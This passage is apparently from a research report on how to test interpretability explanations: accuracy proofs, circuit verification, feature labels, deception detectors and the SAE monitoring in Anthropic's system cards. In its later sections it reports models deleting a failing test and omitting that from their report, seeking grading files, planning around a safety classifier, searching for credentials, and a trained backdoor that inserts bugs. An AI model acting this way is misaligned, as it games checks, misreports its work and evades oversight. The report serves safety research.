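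The explanation saves work by letting one calculation cover many inputs. In one proof, the researchers check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Some of these sequences use only numbers from a given input and have the same largest and last number as that input. If the model is right on all of those, the mathematics of attention guarantees that it is right on the input too. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

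| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Also simplify parts of the calculation | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| A similar proof with a cruder limit on one error | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |

These bounds apply to average accuracy over all inputs, weighted equally, so they do not guarantee the answer to any particular input. A bound of 0.9531 allows about 790,000 wrong answers, although the models give about 13,000 on average. The proofs also test the explanation only indirectly, because they bound the network's accuracy. For proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter in models that followed the assumed attention pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy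 and simplicity.

The main obstacle to getting useful accuracy bounds for larger models is that small errors compound. The attention scores in these models are computed from a product of several matrices. Approximating the whole product by its simplest pattern causes little error. If the researchers approximate each matrix separately and assume the errors combine in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

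In an invented example where each of four factors may be wrong by 10%, the worst-case error in their product is 1.1⁴ − 1, or 46%. With 40 factors, the worst-case error is about 44 times the correct value. Independent random errors of about 10% would typically combine to only about 20% for four factors and 70% for 40. A proof can use these smaller figures only if it shows that the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case.

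Computation is another limit, because moving from 64 numbers to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would multiply the 64³ term by nearly 500 million. Real language models also have many layers and component types that these models lack.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained a guarantee for individual inputs by covering a much smaller region. They require that

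‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a chosen image,

where C(z) and G(z) are the outputs of the circuit and the full network. Verification software checks this by running both on the same input and bounding the difference between their outputs. Across four image datasets, circuits from an ordinary search that relied on sampled inputs met the requirement in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. When the software had to approve every removal, all the circuits met it by construction. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, these circuits had about 19 filters on average instead of 16, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

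Hadad and colleagues also varied the replacement activations. In 33% to 63% of cases, circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within the allowed error for every replacement in the chosen region.

The guarantee here covers changes to the test input, whereas the one for certified circuits in the previous section covers changes to the discovery examples. This guarantee applies only near the chosen images, so a second photograph of the same object may fall outside it. The networks were small because current verification software cannot handle the largest models. Text is also difficult, because tokens cannot be changed slightly the way pixels can.

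### Keeping the search to plausible inputs

One objection to worst-case tests is that they may rely on inputs nobody would ever write. Another is that a thorough search would find a failure in any explanation, since an explanation simpler than the network will usually differ from it somewhere. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens, so the existence of one text on which a label or circuit fails is weak evidence about its quality.

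Wu and colleagues add that the result for any single prompt is very weak evidence about whether a circuit and a network use similar algorithms, because the two may agree on that prompt and differ almost everywhere else. Adding connections to a circuit can also make it match the network less well on one prompt but better overall, so one failing prompt is a poor reason to prefer another circuit.

The objection is weaker against the matched pairs in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, because the failing prompts came from the task's own templates and describe everyday gift-giving. The year comparison circuit passed the same test, so a circuit can pass a search limited to realistic prompts.

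Li and colleagues also tested a more natural change. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. With the same Gemma 2 9B SAE, about 69% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the individual features selected for the test switched on or off. The 69% is an average over the synonyms, while the earlier figures used the most damaging token found at each position, so the figure for the worst synonym would probably be lower. Averaging cannot explain the result for individual features, because even a few switches would have raised the average above zero. The strongest features thus seem stable under ordinary rewording but vulnerable to tokens chosen to disrupt them. Which of these matters depends on the claim being tested.

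A search can also keep its inputs plausible by starting from real prompts and editing them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this to test explanations of a model's behaviour, not its internals. An automated agent samples responses to many prompts, picks out unexpected responses, and edits the prompts to find what caused them. The measured effects of the edits then serve as test cases, because a good explanation should help predict which edits change the response. The same approach could produce near misses like the hand-built ones described earlier, but for many more prompts.

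A researcher can test whether a failure is isolated by writing new prompts that share its apparent cause. The IOI study grouped all its prompts by object and place, and the worst errors were especially large for kisses and necklaces. New prompts about other romantic gifts would be a stronger test. If the circuit usually succeeds on them, the kisses and necklaces were probably exceptions, but if it often fails, the explanation has a gap that a better circuit might fill.

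## Matching the test inputs to a safety-relevant claim

An explanation with a known weakness may be good enough for one safety claim and useless for another. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature labeled "harmful requests". If the feature is active on all harmful requests, studying it can reveal how the network handles harmful input in general, but if it is active on only some of them, studying it reveals only how the network handles those. The texts that activate the feature may look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to decide what to claim and then choose inputs that could prove the claim wrong.

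### From a claim to a set of inputs

A test is honest if its inputs could have shown the claim to be false and the researcher did not choose them with the result in view. The following steps help:

1. State the claim with its scope. "The feature is active on harmful requests" could mean on all of them, on most of them, or only on them.
2. Name the population. "Harmful requests" is too vague until the researcher specifies who sends them, in which languages, and who decides what counts as harmful.
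3. Fix the test inputs before seeing any scores, along with a rule for unclear cases.
4. Keep the test inputs apart from those that produced the explanation.
5. Report each kind of input separately, with the number of inputs.
6. Narrow the claim to the inputs that the test covered.

The third step prevents a researcher from picking a favourable test set, even unintentionally. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of harmful requests, and a researcher scores it on ten random samples of 100. By chance alone, the best of the ten scores would be about 86% on average. A researcher might also reread the requests on which the feature was inactive and decide that some were not harmful. The researcher may be right, but unless the requests that activated the feature are reviewed just as strictly, the score can only go up.

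The fourth step applies to the inputs used to select a unit as well as those used to write its label. Suppose a researcher has ten pairs of texts, each with one harmful and one harmless request, and looks for a feature that is more active on the harmful text in every pair. An unrelated feature that was equally likely to be more active on either text would pass with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so an SAE with a million such features would contain nearly 1,000 that passed by chance. Most SAE features are inactive on both texts, so the real number would be much lower, but only new pairs can show whether the selected feature passed by chance.

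The right inputs depend on the claim:

| Claim | Inputs that can test it | Figure that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes the unit's typical behaviour | A random sample from a named corpus, reweighted if it has extra activating inputs | The label's recall and precision on that corpus |
| The unit is a detector that must not miss cases | Inputs that fit the label, of every kind the detector will meet, including rare kinds and attempts to evade it | The label's precision on the worst kind |
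| The unit responds to nothing else | Activating inputs from varied corpora, including weak activations, and near misses that do not fit the label | The share of activating inputs that the label does not fit |
| A circuit is the only route to a behaviour | Every kind of prompt that produces the behaviour, with the circuit ablated and the rest of the network intact | The most behaviour that remains on any kind of prompt |
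| Something is absent | Inputs likely to bring it out, and cases in which researchers know it is present | The detection rate in the known cases, and an upper limit on how often it occurs elsewhere |

A high faithfulness score does not establish the fourth claim, because other parts of the network may also be able to produce the behaviour. Suppose that ablating a "refusal circuit" cuts refusals of harmful English requests from 98% to 3%, but the network still refuses 40% of harmful requests in other languages. The circuit is then the main mechanism for refusing in English, but the network has at least one other mechanism for refusing. Researchers should also test the ablated network on harmless prompts, because if it produces nonsense on those too, the drop in refusals may only reflect general damage.

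Claims of absence are the hardest to test. If a feature for some concept never activates, the concept may be absent, the feature may miss it, or the test inputs may not have brought it out. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by testing cases where they know the concept is present. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the test gives a false alarm for 5% of models without one. If the test detects 80% of the hidden goals that researchers have deliberately trained into other models, a negative result lowers the probability from 10% to about 2%. If it detects only 20% of them, the probability falls to about 9%, so a negative result is very weak evidence of absence. Both calculations assume that a deliberately trained goal is as easy to detect as one that arose by accident.

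### One feature, three kinds of request

Suppose a company wants to use a "harmful requests" feature to screen messages to a chatbot. Researchers collect three kinds of harmful requests and record the share of each kind that activates the feature. This share is the label's precision on that kind. The figures are invented.

| Kind of request | Share of harmful requests | Score | Missed per 100,000 harmful requests |
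|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 90% | 0.95 | 4,500 |
| Other languages | 9% | 0.70 | 2,700 |
| Coded wording | 1% | 0.20 | 800 |

Weighted by traffic, the overall score is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.92.

With equal weights it is (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.20)/3, or 0.62. The lowest score is 0.20.

The 0.92 figure supports the claim that the feature is active on most of the harmful requests the company now receives. It is also the right figure for predicting how many harmful requests the screen will miss next week if the traffic stays the same. More than half of the missed requests are in ordinary English, so reducing errors there could prevent more misses than eliminating every error on coded wording.

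The 0.20 score is the relevant one for a claim that the feature detects harmful requests however people word them. The feature stays inactive on four out of five coded requests, and people who use coded wording may be the ones trying hardest to avoid detection. This is only the lowest of three scores, and a fourth kind of request could score lower. Every row of the table refutes the claim that the feature is active on all harmful requests.

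The 0.62 is harder to interpret. It would be the overall score if each kind made up a third of harmful requests, but they don't. Equal weights can help compare two features when nobody knows the future mix of requests. But the average depends on how the researcher divides the requests. If the researcher splits coded wording into three categories, such as slang, misspellings and ciphers, and each scores 0.20, the average falls to 0.45 although the feature has not changed.

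The traffic can also change in response to the screen. If users learn that coded requests get through, and these grow from 1% to 30% of harmful requests while the ratio between the other two kinds stays the same, the weighted score drops from 0.92 to 0.71. Readers can calculate the score for any mix if the company publishes the three separate scores, but not if it publishes only the 0.92.

Separate scores also require a different sample. Among 900 harmful requests drawn at random, only about nine would use coded wording, and the score for that kind would have a standard error of 0.13. With 300 of each kind, the standard error for coded wording would be about 0.02. The weighted average would be slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.012 instead of 0.009, but that loss is worth accepting to get a usable estimate of the weakest case.

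None of these figures supports a claim that the feature is active only on harmful requests, because the test contained no harmless ones. The base rate matters here, as it did for labels. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the feature is also active on 1% of harmless requests, only about 8% of the requests it flags will be harmful. To find out what causes the false alarms, the researchers would need to test harmless inputs that resemble harmful requests, such as a news report about a bombing or a nurse's question about a fatal dose.

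### Deception and the shortage of test cases

The procedure assumes that someone can collect inputs and tell which ones fit the label. For deception, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To label a transcript as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

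Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction between strategic and non-strategic deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently if the opponent seemed likely to see through the bluff. Only the poker player's behaviour is strategic. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum.

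Researchers often get models to lie by putting them in a fictional scenario. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent, and the US president asks it about a possible breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro promised the president that all the documents were secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. A novelist who writes lines for a lying character is not trying to deceive the reader, and the model may not have been either.

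Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like these in real use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written a MASK prompt. Asking about realism may itself make a model more likely to call a prompt unrealistic, so the answers do not prove that the model treated the scenario as fiction while playing its role.

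In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about modifying a virus, says that the correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that knows the answer but gives a wrong letter seems to be lying, but Smith and colleagues think Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter. They also consider that it may have been trying to deceive the user but could not suppress its usual disclaimer.

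A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so the claim was false but not a lie. By contrast, after a MASK prompt, telling the model to stop roleplaying was almost always enough to make it identify itself as Gemini.

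A "deception" feature that is active on 95% of instructed lies therefore scores 0.95 on instructed lies. It may also be active when a model deceives someone strategically, if the network uses the same mechanism for both. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but note that nobody can test it without examples of strategic deception. A low score on instructed lies would be just as hard to interpret, because a good detector of strategic deception might correctly stay inactive when a model lies only because it was told to.

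They discuss five partial remedies. The first is to look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its reason for making them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. The approach also misses deception that relies on true statements. In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to make five failing tests pass. It succeeded, but its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test and reported the five successes without mentioning the deletion. A detector of false statements might not flag that report.

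The second remedy is to label examples using the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is usually clear. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention, and a detector could score well on the resulting dataset just by responding to words about deception. Future models may be able to plan a deception without writing the plan down, which is when a detector of internal activity would be most useful.

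Researchers can also train a false belief into a model and then train the model to conceal it. They have to check that the model holds the belief, because the first step sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. The check is harder once the model has learned not to admit the belief. Beliefs that affect the model's actions are more promising. For example, researchers have trained a model to believe that the user is a particular gender, which changes its behaviour even though it avoids revealing the belief.

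A fourth option is to study agents that run code or use other tools, because their actions may contradict what they say. This is closer to how people catch liars, but in a realistic task suspicious behaviour also has more possible innocent explanations. The last option is to develop detectors on simple cases and hope they work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that they might, but a developer would need evidence that they do before taking a major step such as withdrawing a model.

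Counterfactual tests can improve the labels in all of these approaches. A researcher could test whether a dog that whines at the door is trying to fool its owner by seeing whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. For a language model, a researcher could write two versions of a prompt, one saying that the user will check the answer and the other saying that the user cannot. A model that lies only when the lie could succeed is a better test case than one that lies every time. This result is still not conclusive, since the model might have learned a simple rule about users who check.

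Until better examples exist, the last step of the procedure matters most. A researcher can usefully claim that a feature is active on most lies in a named set of roleplay prompts, but calling the feature a deception detector without qualification goes far beyond what the test supports.

### Labeled features in developers' safety documents

Anthropic has used SAE features in its published safety assessments, calling them "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the method in more detail. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline then built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find features for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being evaluated. Researchers added features they had noticed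 while studying individual transcripts.

The company used these features to monitor training. It sampled transcripts, recorded each feature's highest activation in each one, and flagged transcripts where this value exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. Researchers then read the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that specified how its work would be graded.

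The card's figures show the top-activating examples for these features and the output tokens each feature promotes. The card's section on the model's internals gives no explanation scores for the labels and does not report what the contrasting pairs contained, whether the company tested the features on new pairs, or how many flagged transcripts were false alarms. A reader can therefore see what the features respond to most strongly, but not how often they miss the behaviour their labels describe. The 99th-percentile rule does not measure this either, since each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts similar to the calibration set whether its label is good or bad.

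A poor label may not matter much when a researcher uses a feature only to find transcripts to read, because it would only waste some reading time. If a transcript shows the model searching for the grading criteria, the transcript itself is the evidence.

The labels matter more when Anthropic uses them to say what the model was aware of. Anthropic concludes in the card that features indicating some awareness that an action is unsafe or against the rules are "often" active when the model does something transgressive. This claim holds only if the features distinguish such awareness from risky code or talk of rules. In one case, features for policy violations and secrecy were active while the model planned a way around a safety classifier. A second tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model saw its plan as legitimate. Anthropic decided that the features were tracking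 the circumvention itself, not a belief that it was wrong.

Anthropic also tested some features by changing their activations. In a transcript where the model searched for credentials, strongly amplifying the feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse to continue. Suppressing the feature made it pursue the task by ordinary means. This is better evidence of the feature's role than a list of texts that activate it, but it comes from a single transcript. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the unwanted behaviour.

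Two further cases show why the miss rate matters. In the first, the model was told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No concerning features were active as it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had exposed the answer by accident. In the second, the model deleted the test mentioned above. The tool that describes activations in words indicated that the model was thinking about a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for this. They suspected a limitation of the SAE, which might have been too small to learn the feature.

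So the inactive features counted as evidence in the first case but not in the second. There was some reason for this, since features related to cheating became strongly active in the first case as soon as the answer appeared, which showed that they could activate in that transcript. But a feature that responds to having a leaked answer may not respond to planning to get one. To support the conclusion that the search was accidental, Anthropic could check whether the same features activate in transcripts where a model deliberately searched for an answer.

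The labels play a smaller part in Anthropic's overall judgment of risk. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. That rating relies mainly on behavioural tests, internal use, and monitoring of the model's training and actions. When discussing whether models up to Opus 4.6 could be hiding misaligned goals, Anthropic writes that it is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of work on model internals. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the update also concludes that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". The strength of that claim depends on how reliably the assessment would have found such a propensity.

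A later statement about awareness is broader. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. This brief wording could mean that the model is aware during all such actions or during most of the ones examined, and the two claims would require different tests.

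In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic does report separate results for another kind of detector, the language models that monitor Mythos Preview's actions inside the company. The version in use at the time flagged all of the synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An average of these results would depend on how many transcripts of each kind the company included. Separate figures show which attacks the monitor catches and which it misses, and results for a labeled feature could be reported the same way.

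### How far a stated dataset can support a claim

One defence of narrow testing is that every measurement applies to some population. An explanation of how a network handles 15 IOI templates can be correct, and researchers can learn something about attention heads from it, even if it does not apply to other sentences. If explanations had to hold on every possible text, almost none would pass, and a precise claim about a named dataset would seem no better than a guess. Others can also check a narrow claim more easily, provided that its authors publish the dataset and the details on van der Ben and colleagues' checklist.

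Developers do not control which inputs a deployed model will receive, so there is a case for demanding more than a good score on a fixed dataset. Users ask about new subjects, companies connect models to new tools, and some people look for inputs that safety measures miss. The model may also respond differently to a test. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos Preview, the model showed some sign of being aware that it was being evaluated in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without saying so, compared with about 0.3% in a sample of ordinary coding sessions.

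An exercise in the *Alignment Risk Update* illustrates the problem. Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after someone had used it in several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit did not detect the model, although audits had succeeded in all three earlier exercises. The triggering conditions did not occur in the audit or in Anthropic's own use of its models at the time, though Anthropic considers them plausible in real use.

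Anthropic argues that a real model with this flaw would not have caused harm through it unless its use changed, for example if it were given a new tool. This reasonably defends a claim limited to current use. But that claim could become false even if the model stays the same, so the developer has to watch for changes in use and repeat the test when they occur. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the trained model's harmful behaviour, which gave the company a second defence that did not depend on the audit's inputs.

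The two positions are compatible as long as a claim covers only the dataset it was tested on. A research paper can limit itself to such a claim, but a developer who uses an explanation to justify releasing a model is predicting how it will perform on inputs that nobody has collected yet. A score on a stated dataset is a good start, but the developer also needs searches for failures, tests on models with known problems, and safeguards that still work if the explanation is wrong. How much of this is necessary depends on what would happen if the explanation failed. A label that misses a fifth of cases may be acceptable if people read every flagged transcript and other monitors cover the rest. But even a score of 0.95 on instructed lies is not enough if the only reason to believe that a model isn't deceiving anyone is that the label flagged nothing.
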